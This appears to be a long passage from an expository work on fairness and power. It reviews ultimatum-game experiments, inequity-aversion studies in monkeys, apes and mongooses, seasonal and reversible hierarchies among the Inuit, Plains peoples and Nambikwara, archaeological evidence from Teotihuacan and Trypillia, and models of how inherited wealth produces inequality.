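Fehr and Schmidt's formula shows why a weak threat can fail even when the responder carries it out. With the same two players as before and δ at 0.9, the responder refuses an offer of nothing because she prefers to shrink the gap. But the proposer still has a utility of 0.9 × 70 = 63, which is more than the 60 he would get from an accepted offer of 25. In the ordinary game, her refusal would have left him with 0.

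Average offers could fall because everyone becomes a little less fair or because some people become much less fair. To find out which, van Dijk, De Cremer and Handgraaf (2004), in *Social value orientations and the strategic use of fairness in ultimatum bargaining*, first sorted Dutch students by how they divided points with an imaginary partner. In one choice, the options were 500 points each, 560 for oneself and 300 for the partner, or 500 for oneself and 100 for the partner. Students who usually chose equal shares were classed as "prosocials", and those who usually chose the most for themselves or the biggest lead over the partner as "proselfs".

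All the students then played the proposer and divided 100 chips. In one experiment the chips were worth twice as much to the proposer as to the responder, and only some of the responders supposedly knew this. In the other, δ was either 0 or 0.9. The table shows the average number of chips offered.

| | Proselfs | Prosocials |
|---|---|---|
| Responder knows the chips' value | 57.9 | 59.1 |
| Responder doesn't know | 43.5 | 55.6 |
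| Refusal destroys everything (δ = 0) | 45.8 | 48.4 |
| Refusal destroys 10 percent (δ = 0.9) | 31.7 | 44.8 |

When the responder was well informed and could destroy everything, prosocials and proselfs made similar offers. Proselfs offered much less when the responder was easy to fool or too weak to do much harm. Prosocials also offered slightly less, but the differences were not statistically significant. In the second experiment, proselfs facing a weak responder expected her to be dissatisfied with their offer and thought she might well refuse it. They rated earning money as no more important than proselfs facing a strong responder did, so they had not become greedier.

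About 44 percent of the students the researchers could classify in the second experiment were proselfs. A society with that mixture might look fair as long as everyone could retaliate, but if some members lost that power, it would become clear who had been fair only out of caution. How the weak were then treated would depend heavily on who had power over them. The evidence is limited, though, because the students were playing for a few guilders and because even prosocials in the first experiment didn't offer the roughly 67 chips needed to equalize earnings.

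A different design suggests that power can change how people bargain without changing how much they care about others. In *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game*, Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) had Zürich students bargain online over how to divide 300 simple sums. A refusal doubled the total work, and the rules set which player it would hurt more. A proposer facing a weak responder could offer to do 30 sums and leave her 270. If she refused, he would do 270 and she would do 330. Proposers made such one-sided offers more often when the responder was weak than when they were weak themselves. Yet how much players donated to the Red Cross did not vary with their power. With only 98 completed games, the study could have missed a moderate difference in donations.

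Michel Handgraaf and his colleagues found in *Less power or powerless?* (2008) that offers fell as the balance of power shifted toward the proposer, but rose again when the responder was completely powerless. The simplest version of the power-parity view predicts the opposite, that offers should be lowest when the responder has no power. Proposers stopped seeing a powerless responder as an opponent and felt responsible for her. An earlier study by van Dijk and Vermunt, summarized in *Developing a sentence level fairness metric using word embeddings*, likewise found that dictators felt a stronger duty to share fairly than ultimatum proposers did.

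A desire for fair shares regardless of power cannot explain why offers fell as the responder weakened, and fear of refusal alone cannot explain why they rose once that threat was gone. The mixed position fits this dip best, provided that people apply their sense of responsibility selectively. A responder with only a little power left then does worst, because the proposer still bargains with her but has almost nothing to fear.

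These results don't show that powerlessness is generally safe. The offers rose from their lowest point, and across experiments dictators still give much less than ultimatum proposers offer. Dictators who could not be identified also faced powerless recipients, and they mostly kept everything, so the sense of responsibility may depend on being seen. These proposers also grew up in societies that condemn taking advantage of the helpless, and a few minutes of total power can't show whether their restraint would last through years of it. The responders did not expect to gain from being powerless, and preferred to have more power.

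A powerless person may also get little when two people with power over each other reach a fair bargain between themselves. Güth and Kocher describe a game in which the proposer divided money among himself, a responder who could refuse the offer and a third player who had no say. Neither the proposer nor the responder seemed to care much about the third player, although newspaper readers who played a later version showed some concern.

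## Experiments on fairness in other animals

If the convergence view is right, other social species should at least object to getting less than a partner, as people do in bargaining games. Researchers have looked for this reaction in monkeys, apes, parrots, crows and dogs, among others.

### The cucumber and the grape

In the best-known test, Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal studied brown capuchins, South American monkeys that readily share food. *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003) describes how two capuchins sat side by side behind mesh while an experimenter handed each in turn a small rock. A monkey that gave the rock back within a minute earned food. Both monkeys earned cucumber in the equal condition, but in the unequal condition one of them, the partner, earned a grape instead, which capuchins much prefer.

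These capuchins almost always returned the rock when they and their partner both got cucumber in exchange. When the partner got a grape instead, the females often kept the rock or rejected the cucumber, sometimes throwing one or the other out of the chamber. They refused most often when the partner got a grape without returning a rock. Males didn't react to the inequality in early trials, so the main results come from only five females.

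Refusing an offer in the ultimatum game closes the gap between the players, but a capuchin who refuses the cucumber widens it, because she gets nothing while her partner keeps the grape. If a grape is worth 3 to her and a piece of cucumber 1, Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives her a utility of 1 − 2α for accepting and −3α for refusing, which is lower for any α. A monkey who cared only about food and about not being behind should therefore have taken the cucumber.

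In a 2004 reply to critics, Brosnan and de Waal acknowledged that their monkeys could not change the division. They had wanted to know whether capuchins would notice and react badly to unequal treatment, a reaction they saw as a possible precursor of human inequity aversion.

### Envy or disappointment?

A monkey might also refuse cucumber because she can see a grape. To check this, Brosnan and de Waal tested each female without a partner and put the grapes in the empty compartment next to her. The females often refused cucumber in this test too, but they did so less as the session went on, whereas they refused more over time when a partner was getting the grapes. Brosnan and de Waal's argument that the monkeys were comparing themselves with a partner depends largely on this difference in trend.

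In 2017, Jan Engelmann and his colleagues suggested that the animals might be disappointed in the experimenter, who could have given them better food and didn't. They tested chimpanzees in four conditions. The chimpanzee always got the worse food, while the better food went either to a partner or to an empty room, and either a person or a machine handed it out. The possible explanations make different predictions:

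- If only the sight of better food matters, chimpanzees should refuse equally often in all four conditions.
- If they are disappointed in the person, they should refuse more when a person hands out the food.
- If they object to inequality, they should refuse more when a partner gets the better food.

The chimpanzees refused more when a person handed out the food, and the presence of a partner did not add to their refusals. Long-tailed macaques may differ, since Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues (2023) report that both factors affected their refusals, in *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*. Disappointment also can't fully explain the behavior of dogs, according to the review *Inequity aversion in dogs*, because dogs kept obeying commands without reward for longer when they were alone than when another dog was being rewarded beside them.

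### Sixty thousand trials

Most of these experiments used only a handful of animals, so their results could easily vary by chance. In *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, Ritov, Völter, Engelmann and colleagues (2024) combined the original trial-by-trial data from 23 studies. The data cover 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, in tests where an animal could accept or reject what it was offered.

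They made three comparisons. The effect β is on a logarithmic scale, so the table also shows the change in the odds of refusal (refusals divided by acceptances).

| Comparison | β | Change in odds of refusal | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 0.257 | +29% | 0.09 |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 0.513 | +67% | 0.03 |
| Partner treated better, against better food only on show | −0.001 | None | 0.99 |

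The animals refused food more often when they could see better food, but whether a partner received it made no detectable difference. The result was the same when the analysis included only species with earlier reports of inequity aversion, only chimpanzees, or only capuchins. Studies that used equivalent procedures with people found that a partner's better treatment had an effect beyond that of disappointment.

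The result is strong evidence against a large, general aversion to inequity in these tests, but it does not rule out a moderate one. The third comparison used 17 of the studies, and its margin of error ranges from a 32 percent decrease in the odds of refusal to a 41 percent increase. For capuchins alone, it used just 30 animals. Ritov and colleagues had planned only the first comparison in advance. They could not get data from seven eligible studies, but only one of those had reported inequity aversion.

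The analysis also left out the dog experiments, which mostly count how many commands a dog obeys. It left out tests in which two animals work together for food, too. *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* describes one of these cooperation tests. After cooperating, macaques showed more stress and aggression if they got the smaller share than if the shares were equal. They may have been comparing themselves with their partner, or they may have expected the larger reward they could see.

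Ritov and colleagues suggest that other species may not need a sense of fairness to divide what they gain together, because dominance can settle who gets what. If so, intelligence and cooperation alone would not be enough to produce fairness, contrary to the convergence view.

### The bonobo exception

A few months later, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025), in *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, reported the opposite result for one species. They repeated the token exchange with six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo, keeping both kinds of food in view throughout. The bonobos rarely refused, but refused more often when their partner got the better food. When the researchers added data from an earlier study, for a total of nine bonobos, the odds of completing an exchange were 3.25 times as high when the rewards were equal.

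Radovanović and colleagues then repeated Engelmann's experiment with a person and a machine. The bonobos refused most often when the machine handed out the food and a partner got the better share, which disappointment in a person can't explain. But when a person handed out the food, the bonobos did not refuse more often when a partner was present, although they had done so in the first experiment. The researchers have no good explanation for this.

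The finding that best separates inequity aversion from disappointment comes from only three bonobos, since each animal was tested with either the person or the machine. All three also completed their trials with a partner first because of a problem with the apparatus. The bonobos could use a second device to turn down the unequal offer and still get some food, but they used it no more in one condition than in another.

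The bonobo results are compatible with the meta-analysis, which tested for a pattern across species and could have missed an effect in one of them. It included only five bonobos and did not analyze them separately. Bonobos may really object to unequal treatment, or this small group may have behaved unusually. If bonobos object to it and chimpanzees do not, the trait probably evolved separately in bonobos and humans. That would give the convergence view some support but leave open why chimpanzees, who cooperate a great deal, lack the trait.

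### Two chimpanzee ultimatum games

An ultimatum game is a better test in one respect, because refusing an offer deprives the other player of a reward. In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game* (Jensen, Call and Tomasello, 2007), the proposer chose between two trays of raisins by pulling one halfway toward the cages. The responder could pull it the rest of the way, so that both could eat, or leave it alone for a minute, after which neither got anything.

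In one experiment, a chimpanzee (the proposer) offered a share of ten raisins to another (the responder), who could refuse the offer. The 11 chimpanzees mostly behaved as if they cared only about their own raisins. Proposers who could choose between an even split and keeping eight raisins kept eight 75 percent of the time. Responders refused offers of two raisins only 5 to 14 percent of the time, and no more often when the proposer could have split the raisins evenly. People in a similar game refuse such an offer most often when an even split is available. The responders also hardly ever became agitated, although the same chimpanzees had thrown tantrums or made displays 40 percent of the time in an earlier study when they lost food they already had.

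*Chimpanzees Play the Ultimatum Game* (Proctor, Williamson and colleagues, 2013) reported a different result with tokens. One token was worth three banana slices to each chimpanzee, and the other was worth five to the proposer and one to the responder. The proposer passed a token to the responder, who had to return it to the experimenter before either could eat. The four proposers chose the equal token 58 to 92 percent of the time. They had chosen it 0 to 17 percent of the time when the partner had no part in the exchange.

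Proctor and colleagues think the tokens explain why their results differed from Jensen's. Chimpanzees find it hard to hold back when they see food, and Jensen's responders had to hold back for a minute to refuse an offer. They even accepted 56 percent of offers that gave them nothing, so some of their acceptances may reflect poor self-control rather than indifference to unfairness. Because a token has to pass through the responder's hands, the proposer may also see more clearly that the responder's cooperation matters.

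The token experiment is weaker evidence of fairness than it appears from its percentages. To qualify, a proposer had to choose the selfish token at least 18 times out of 24 with a passive partner, so the low rate of equal choices in that condition was partly a result of how proposers were selected. A chimpanzee confused by the new procedure would have picked the equal token about half the time, and two of the four proposers picked it at rates not significantly different from that. No responder ever refused. However, one responder spat water at her partner and hit the mesh between them, so proposers may have had some reason to worry about her reaction.

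Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano (2021), in *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game*, made refusing easier by giving the responder an outside option. In one version, the proposer could offer one piece of food and keep five, or offer three and keep three. The responder could turn down the offer and take two pieces from another compartment, leaving the proposer with nothing. Responders did this more often after a selfish offer. Proposers made the selfish choice less often when the responder had this alternative.

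The apes offered more to a partner who could do better elsewhere, as the power-parity view predicts. However, the experiment involved only six chimpanzees and three bonobos, and proposers may have reacted to earlier refusals without anticipating new ones. Competition seems to have a similar effect. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun, 2024), two chimpanzees made rival offers to a third, who could accept only one. Proposers tended to raise their offers as these sessions went on, but not when they had no rival. They started lower when they had a rival, however, so their average offer was no higher than without one.

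### Mongooses that can't recognize their own pups

None of these experiments gives good evidence that animals dislike having more than others, the motive that would restrain the strong. Chimpanzees have occasionally refused a reward better than their partner's, but Marshall, Johnstone and colleagues note in *A veil of ignorance can promote fairness in a mammal society* (2021) that usually only humans will give something up to correct an inequality in their own favor. Their experiment shows that animals can still even out an inequality without this motive.

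Banded mongooses are small African carnivores that live in groups of about 10 to 30. The pregnant females in a group usually all give birth on the same morning in a shared den, and then suckle the pups with no apparent preference for their own. After a month the pups leave the den, and each pairs with an adult "escort" who feeds and protects it for about two more months.

Over three years, Marshall and colleagues gave cooked egg to half of the pregnant females in seven banded mongoose groups in Uganda. The fed mothers had heavier pups, averaging an estimated 165 grams compared with 142 grams for the others. The fed mothers then gave their extra care mainly to the pups of unfed mothers. Favoring their own pups would have widened the gap. At 60 to 90 days old, the two sets of pups weighed about the same, and they were equally likely to survive to one year.

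Marshall and colleagues explain this with a model in which each additional unit of food or care helps a pup less than the one before. They use the formula x − x²/2 for a pup's chance of survival, where x is everything it has received before and after birth. Suppose a large pup starts at 0.3 and a small one at 0.1, and a mother has 0.2 units of care to give:

Gain for the large pup = 0.375 − 0.255 = 0.12

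Gain for the small pup = 0.255 − 0.095 = 0.16

A mother who knew that the large pup was hers would care for it, because she gains nothing from the survival of an unrelated pup. If the two pups are equally likely to be hers, she can expect half of each gain, which is 0.06 from the large pup and 0.08 from the small one. It is then in her own interest to help the small pup.

The philosopher John Rawls argued that people would choose fair rules if they chose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. Mongoose mothers don't know which pups are their own, and this has a similar effect. Kinship is an unlikely alternative explanation, since in the model mothers who could recognize their own pups would swap them only if they were far more closely related to each other than these females are.

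The experiment is a problem for both views. The smaller pups caught up although they could neither overpower the adults nor leave, so equal shares do not always depend on the weak being able to resist. But the adults did not need to value fairness either, and they would have lost their reason to help if they had been better able to tell which pups were whose.

Not knowing whose pups are whose also doesn't always lead to equality. A small pup needs more care, so when mothers are in similar condition, each does better if another cares for it. Giving it to the stronger mother benefits both only when she can care for it with much less effort. In ordinary litters, where mothers differ less than in the experiment, larger pups get more care. In the rare cases when females can tell the pups apart, for example because they gave birth on different days, they kill the pups of other females.

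## Seasonal and reversible hierarchies in ethnography and archaeology

In some human societies, leaders gave orders for part of the year and lost that power for the rest. Other societies may have become more equal after a more hierarchical period. In either case, the hierarchy may have ended because people preferred equality or because the leaders had no means of staying in charge.

### Three seasonal orders

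*Seasonal Variations of the Eskimo* (1906), by the French sociologist Marcel Mauss and Henri Beuchat, is the classic study of a seasonal social order. In summer, Inuit families spread out in tents to fish and hunt caribou. Each family kept its own food, and the father or main hunter had firm authority over the household. In winter, people gathered on the coast to hunt seals. Several families moved into one long house or a cluster of houses and shared food widely. A winter house often had a head, but he owed his position to age or skill and could do little more than welcome visitors and assign places.

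Authority was therefore weakest when the most people lived together, possibly because a father who had ruled a lone tent now lived among other adults who could object. Mauss and Beuchat put more weight on the intense religious life of the winter settlement. They relied on other people's reports from across the Arctic, so they may have exaggerated the difference between the two seasons in any one place.

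On the North American Plains, authority was strongest when people gathered. Chiefs could normally persuade but not command. The anthropologist Robert Lowie explains in *Primitive Society* (1920) that this changed during the communal buffalo hunt, when one hunter who moved too soon could scare off the herd and leave the whole camp short of food. During the hunt, a police force banned hunting alone and even stopped women from chopping trees. The police seized an offender's game, beat him, broke his weapons and destroyed his tent. If he resisted, they were likely to kill him on the spot. They also kept war parties from leaving at a bad time and made peace between tribe members whose quarrel might start a feud.

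Tribes assigned this power in different ways. Among the Crow, a camp chief kept his position only while people prospered under him. He chose one of the warrior societies to act as police for a season, and the societies took turns. In *The Dawn of Everything* (2021), Graeber and Wengrow stress that men who gave orders one year might have to take them the next. The Omaha had a council of seven chiefs who served for life and appointed the leader of the hunt, but the chiefs were under his command during the hunt.

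The Hidatsa, close relatives of the Crow, always gave police duty to the same society, the Black Mouths, and still had no king, so rotation between societies wasn't essential. But the Black Mouths were one grade in a series that men climbed as they got older, so the members changed over time. Police on the Plains also faced a population in which every able-bodied man was an armed warrior.

The third classic case is the Nambikwara of western Brazil, whom Claude Lévi-Strauss visited in 1938. He described their chiefs in *The Social and Psychological Aspects of Chieftainship in a Primitive Tribe* (1944). In the dry season, a chief led a small band, choosing the route and organizing the search for food. In the rainy season, people lived in villages and grew crops. A chief could have several wives, while most men had one, and in return he had to be generous. He couldn't force anyone to obey. If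 he demanded too much or failed to find food, families joined another band, and a chief who lost too many followers had to join one himself. Namba and Valiati, in *Contrato e Consentimento entre os Nambiquara*, examine the importance Lévi-Strauss gave to contract and consent in this arrangement.

In Graeber and Wengrow's reading, Nambikwara chiefs changed their behavior with the seasons, giving orders on the march and relying on gentle persuasion in the village. Lévi-Strauss thought chiefs depended on consent throughout the year, so the difference was one of degree. The anthropologist Paul Aspelin, who worked with the Nambikwara decades later, also argued that they spent much more of the year in their villages than Lévi-Strauss believed. The case is better evidence that followers could desert a chief than that the Nambikwara had two political systems.

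| | Who held power | When | Over what | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inuit | Father or main hunter | Summer | His household and its food | Families moved into shared winter houses |
| Crow | One warrior society | One season, mainly during the hunt | Hunting, raids, quarrels | Another society took over |
| Nambikwara | Band chief | Mainly the dry season | Route, camp, search for food | Return to the village, or followers left |

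The deepest inequalities could also persist from one season to the next. The Kwakwaka'wakw of the Pacific Northwest took different names and titles in winter and summer, but their slaves remained enslaved all year.

### From Ice Age graves to temporary rulers

If recent peoples changed their politics with the season, Ice Age foragers may have done so too. Wengrow and Graeber (2015), in *Farewell to the ‘childhood of man’*, use this idea to explain the grand burials and monuments of the Upper Paleolithic, between about 40,000 and 10,000 years ago. At Sunghir in Russia, mourners buried a man and two children with roughly 13,000 beads of mammoth ivory about 34,000 years ago. Archaeologists often interpret such graves as evidence of rank, and the rich graves of children as evidence of inherited rank, because children have had little time to earn rank themselves.

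Wengrow and Graeber point out that these burials are few and far apart, and that archaeologists have not found the palaces, storehouses or fortifications that a lasting ruling class might have left. Many of the burials and monuments are in places where people probably gathered seasonally, for instance to hunt migrating herds. Wengrow and Graeber conclude that hierarchies may have formed at these gatherings and dissolved when people dispersed. They think people switched deliberately, because living under both arrangements had taught them that neither was inevitable.

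*The Dawn of Everything* extends the argument to most of human history. It describes three freedoms that many people once had: to move away, to disobey, and to rearrange their social relationships. It argues that scholars should ask how societies got stuck in one form of hierarchy, rather than how hierarchy first arose.

The weakest step in the argument is inferring rulers from rich graves. If each Sunghir bead took an hour to make, one person working full time would have needed more than six years to make 13,000, but 50 people working five hours a day could have finished in 52 days. A chief might have ordered the work, but a grieving community might also have done it willingly during one long gathering, or used beads that families had collected over generations. Several people in elaborate Ice Age graves had unusual bodies, including one of the Sunghir children, whose thighbones were bowed.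 Mourners may have honored or feared such people for reasons unrelated to power.

Even if the dead held power, a grave can't show that the power was temporary. A chief for life and a chief for the summer could receive the same burial. The lack of palaces is also weak evidence of temporary power, because mobile people would be unlikely to build them whatever their politics.

Archaeologists also can't tell from seasonal gatherings alone which season was the hierarchical one. Of the three classic cases, only the Plains peoples had stronger leaders when they gathered, while the Inuit and the Nambikwara had stronger leaders when they dispersed. An archaeologist who assumed that people in a large Inuit winter settlement had gathered under a chief would therefore be wrong.

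Göbekli Tepe in southeastern Turkey, where people put up huge carved pillars about 11,500 years ago, shows how uncertain the evidence for seasonal gatherings can be. Gazelle bones suggest large hunts between midsummer and autumn, which fits a seasonal gathering. But excavators have since found houses and what look like rainwater tanks, so some people may have lived there all year.

In The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah compared several claims in *The Dawn of Everything* with their sources and thought the book went further than the sources did. The seasonal account of Ice Age societies remains plausible but unconfirmed. A good test would follow the same group through the year, for example by matching a rich burial ground with the ordinary camps its people used in other months and checking whether the richly buried had eaten better than others all their lives.

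### Variety between places or between seasons

Singh and Glowacki's diverse-histories model can explain the same graves without seasonal rulers, since it allows for permanently unequal communities in the Pleistocene. It starts from diet and ecology, whereas Graeber and Wengrow stress political choice. The two accounts are compatible, since a society could be more hierarchical than its neighbors and also change with the season. But they predict different remains. A permanently ranked community should leave large houses and rich graves in one place over many generations, while a seasonal one should leave long gaps between occupations.

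The disagreement also affects theories of human nature. Singh and Glowacki infer from the variety of past societies that human psychology is flexible and did not evolve only for life in small egalitarian bands. Seasonal hierarchy would be a further problem for Boehm's argument that generations of leveling selected against domineering people. If a forceful man could gain extra wives by leading for half the year, as a Nambikwara chief could, leveling in the other half might not have reduced how many children he had.

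Other researchers have defended the study of mobile foragers. *The origins of human society are more complex than we thought*, in The Conversation, responds to the charge that such research treats history as progress from savagery to civilization. It explains that scholars abandoned those stages long ago and that the model of the small egalitarian band comes from a 1966 conference called Man the Hunter. That answers the charge about progress but doesn't establish how common such bands were in the Pleistocene.

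Singh and Glowacki also argue that outside rule made some recent foragers more equal than they had been, but early reports from North America show that weak leadership isn't always a product of colonial rule. Lowie found that white officials there tended to strengthen chiefs. A Jesuit wrote in 1612 that nobody among the Algonquian peoples of eastern Canada had to obey their leaders. In the eighteenth century, James Adair, who knew the peoples of the Southeast well, called the power of their chiefs "an empty sound". Many of these peoples farmed, and all had met Europeans, so the reports can't establish what Pleistocene foragers were like.

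### Large settlements with small differences

Equality is harder to keep or restore in cities and very large villages, because their residents can't all watch one another. Teotihuacan, in central Mexico, had about 100,000 people in an area of nearly 20 square kilometers. Most lived in walled compounds shared by several families, with lime-plaster floors and porches. An archaeologist's article on ArtsJournal (2018) describes this housing as remarkably spacious for the ancient world, and the residents as economically more equal than those of any other known Mesoamerican society.

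Graeber and Wengrow see Teotihuacan as a city that changed course. Its people first built enormous pyramids and sacrificed many people at one of them, the Temple of the Feathered Serpent. Later, someone burned and desecrated that temple, and the city put its resources into good housing for most residents. This sequence would fit either a revolt against a ruling group or a decision by the rulers themselves to change course.

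The evidence that inequality fell is much weaker than the evidence that it was low. Builders put up most of the roughly 2,000 compounds in a short period around AD 200, and archaeologists know almost nothing about the houses that stood there before. Residents also didn't all live in the same kind of housing. Michael E. Smith (2016), in *Housing and Society at Teotihuacan*, lists non-royal palaces as well as houses of perishable materials, which leave few traces. If the poorest people lived in those perishable houses, a comparison of compounds would miss them.

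Two compounds of equal size may also contain very unequal homes, so Smith, Chatterjee and colleagues used network methods to identify the individual dwellings inside excavated compounds in *Apartment Compounds, Households, and Population in the Ancient City of Teotihuacan, Mexico*. They also confirmed and refined an older classification of the city's housing by wealth, so the differences in wealth were real. Even residents with similar homes could have had an unequal say in how the city was run, since whoever laid it out on a grid may have had a great deal of authority.

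About 6,000 years ago, farmers in what is now Ukraine built the Trypillia mega-sites, some with well over a thousand houses. Hofmann, Müller-Scheeßel and Müller (2024), in *Trypillia mega-sites*, compared the floor areas of about 7,000 houses at 38 Trypillia sites, using house size as a rough measure of wealth. Inequality between households was lower at the mega-sites for several generations. It then rose again, and people later abandoned the sites.

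Hofmann and colleagues suggest that the renewed inequality may explain why people left. If so, farming families escaped a growing hierarchy much as foragers do, but more slowly and on a far larger scale. The timing alone doesn't establish the cause, though, since exhausted soil or conflict could also have driven people away. The houses may have been similar at first only because people built many of them at once to a common plan. Some archaeologists also think the mega-sites were partly seasonal gathering places, in which case a family's house there may be a poor measure of its wealth during the rest of the year.

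Mohenjo-daro, a city of the Indus civilization in present-day Pakistan, also became more equal over time. According to Observatory's *Building Fairer Cities*, each new wave of house construction lowered the Gini coefficient, which eventually reached 0.23, about the same as in the earliest farming villages. Nobody knows why, but the article offers several possible reasons, including equal access to land and fuel for bricks, limits on house size, and punishment of people who built ostentatious houses. Bricks had standard proportions across the city, which suggests that Mohenjo-daro had effective government, whether or not it had rulers.

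### What made a hierarchy reversible

On the Plains, families could not easily leave during the hunt, because a family on its own had little chance against a herd. After the hunt, families could support themselves in smaller groups, and the police lost most of their power over them, as the power-parity view predicts. The Inuit case fits this view less well. Leaving a settlement in an Arctic winter was dangerous, and Lowie reports that a Greenlander needed the general consent of a winter hamlet to settle there. Yet authority was weaker in winter. If the power-parity view is right, the presence of other adults must have limited authority more than the ability to leave did.

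Leaders who lived by their own hunting also had no store of food to support guards. The clearest contrast is the Natchez ruler of the lower Mississippi, who collected the best game, fish and crops as tribute. He held power all year and could order subjects to work without pay or have them killed, although a council and the abler village chiefs may have limited him at times. But tribute alone did not give a leader this much power. A Tsimshian chief on the northwest coast also received tribute, yet he had to compensate the families of men who died under his command in war and could not announce a great feast without his council's consent.

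Custom could end a leader's term without a confrontation. Among the Crow, a different society took over as the police when the season changed. This custom was easy to keep because the outgoing police were only one of several equally well-armed groups.

Short terms of office do not by themselves make a society equal. Lowie describes a West African case in which governors reportedly lasted only two years on average, because a secret society called the Ogboni poisoned those who acted against its interests. The Ogboni also terrorized everyone else and seized the property of rising men. The Ogboni could remove a ruler at will, but the hierarchy remained, as it does when chimpanzees overthrow an alpha.

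The seasonal cases don't show whether leaders gave up power out of fairness, because a Crow warrior or a Nambikwara chief could not have kept it against everyone else's will. A better test would be a ruler who had guards and full storehouses and still stepped down. The rulers of Teotihuacan, if it had any, might have had both, but archaeologists can't tell whether they gave up power willingly, lost it in a revolt, or kept it and built better houses for their subjects.

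## Storage, land and inheritance: measuring how durable inequality arose

The leader of a Plains buffalo hunt or a Nambikwara band owned little that he could guard and leave to his son. In many later societies, children started life rich or poor depending on their family's wealth. Whether such inequality develops depends partly on how people make their living.

### Wealth that lasts

A farmer with a full granary can feed his family through the winter, or feed followers who will work and fight for him, whereas a hunter's meat soon rots. The table compares the main kinds of wealth.

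| | Can people store it? | Can they defend it? | Can a ruler tax it? | Do children inherit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength and skill | No | No need | Only by making people work | Partly |
| Allies and exchange partners | No | Hardly | No | Partly |
| Fresh meat and wild plants | For days | With difficulty | With difficulty | No |
| Dried fish and grain | For months or years | Yes, in one place | Easily | Yes, until someone eats it |
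| Herds | Yes, and they multiply | Yes, though raiders can drive them off | Unless the herders move away | Yes |
| Fields and fishing sites | Permanently | Yes | Yes, through the harvest | Yes |

Storage and land also give a farmer more to lose by leaving than a mobile forager has. How much the farmer loses depends on what land is still free elsewhere. Suppose a family can grow 10 sacks of grain on good land that a richer neighbor controls, or 6 on free land nearby. The neighbor can demand up to 4 sacks before the family would do better to leave. If newcomers then settle the free land until only soil that yields 3 sacks remains, the neighbor can demand up to 7, even though the family is as strong as before, because its alternative to staying is worse.

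The economists Gregory Dow and Clyde Reed proposed a model in which an elite claims the best sites and pays its tenants only what they could earn on open land. Kohler, Bogaard and colleagues (2025) consider this model among other explanations in *Economic inequality is fueled by population scale, land-limited production, and settlement hierarchies*, a comparison of ancient houses around the world.

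### Foragers with nobles and slaves

Durable inequality does not require farming. On the Pacific coast of North America, from southern Alaska to Washington State, people grew no staple crops. They caught large numbers of salmon during short yearly runs, dried or smoked the fish, and lived on it in permanent winter villages. Kin groups owned the best fishing places and passed them down. Many of these societies had hereditary nobles, commoners and slaves. The slaves were mostly people captured in raids and their descendants, and their owners could sell them, give them away or kill them.

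A captive far from home could not leave or call on relatives for help, so the power-parity view predicts that he would fare very badly. Slaves were also a kind of wealth, because owners could use them to catch and prepare more fish and could pass them on like land.

Kohler and colleagues' database includes 16 forager settlements on this coast, dating from about 1000 BC to AD 910. Their Gini coefficients, calculated from house sizes, reached 0.38, compared with an average of 0.22 for all settlements without established farming. The 0.38 figure probably understates the inequality, because nobles, commoners and slaves often lived in the same house. Other researchers have found higher coefficients at fortified forager sites in western Siberia from about 6000 BC.

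### How inheritance turns luck into inequality

A family can become rich through a good harvest or poor through an illness. These differences disappear within a generation if all children start from the same position, but the effects of luck accumulate if children inherit most of their family's gain or loss. Borgerhoff Mulder, Bowles and colleagues (2009) describe this process with a simple model in *Intergenerational Wealth Transmission and the Dynamics of Inequality in Small-Scale Societies*.

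They measure wealth by its logarithm, so that each doubling counts as an equal step. If zero stands for the average of these logarithms, the model is:

log wealth = b × parent's log wealth + chance

The number b is the share of the parents' advantage or disadvantage that a child can expect to inherit. The lower it is, the more a family's wealth depends on things open to everyone, such as common land or shared knowledge.

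The variance of log wealth measures how widely families are spread around the average. Multiplying every value by b multiplies the variance by b². Chance is independent of the parents' wealth, so its variance is simply added:

children's variance = b² × parents' variance + chance variance

Inequality stops changing when both generations have the same variance. Calling that variance V gives V = b²V + chance variance, and therefore:

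V = chance variance ÷ (1 − b²)

The next table gives the result for three values of b, along with the wealth of a family that starts at four times the typical level. The last column assumes a chance variance of 0.2 and a bell-shaped distribution of log wealth.

| b | Child's expected wealth | Grandchild's expected wealth | V ÷ chance variance | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.3 times typical | 1.1 times typical | 1.04 | 0.25 |
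| 0.6 | 2.3 times typical | 1.6 times typical | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times typical | 2.4 times typical | 2.78 | 0.40 |

An increase in b raises inequality more when b is already high. Going from 0.2 to 0.6 raises the variance by half, while going from 0.6 to 0.8 raises it by almost 80 percent. If b reached 1, there would be no steady state, and inequality would grow in every generation.

So durable inequality can develop without anyone setting out to dominate. A society can also limit inequality without stopping people from getting rich, as long as it reduces how much they pass on. Demand sharing and cattle theft that targets large herds both lower b because they take more from people who have more.

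### Twenty-one populations

Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues estimated b for 43 kinds of wealth in 21 populations, from the Hadza to farmers and merchants in England between 1540 and 1845. They covered material wealth, embodied wealth such as body weight and hunting skill, and relational wealth such as exchange partners. They averaged the results, giving more weight to the kinds that mattered most for people's well-being in each economy.

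| | Populations | Weight of material wealth | b for material wealth | b for all wealth | Gini for all wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foragers | 5 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Gardeners | 4 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Herders | 4 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Farmers | 8 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.48 |

The gardeners grew crops without plows and had more land than they could work. They were about as equal as the foragers, although anthropologists had long considered foragers uniquely egalitarian. Gurven, Borgerhoff Mulder and colleagues (2010) put the conclusion in the title of a companion paper, *Domestication Alone Does Not Lead to Inequality*. Inequality seems to depend on whether people own something scarce that they can defend.

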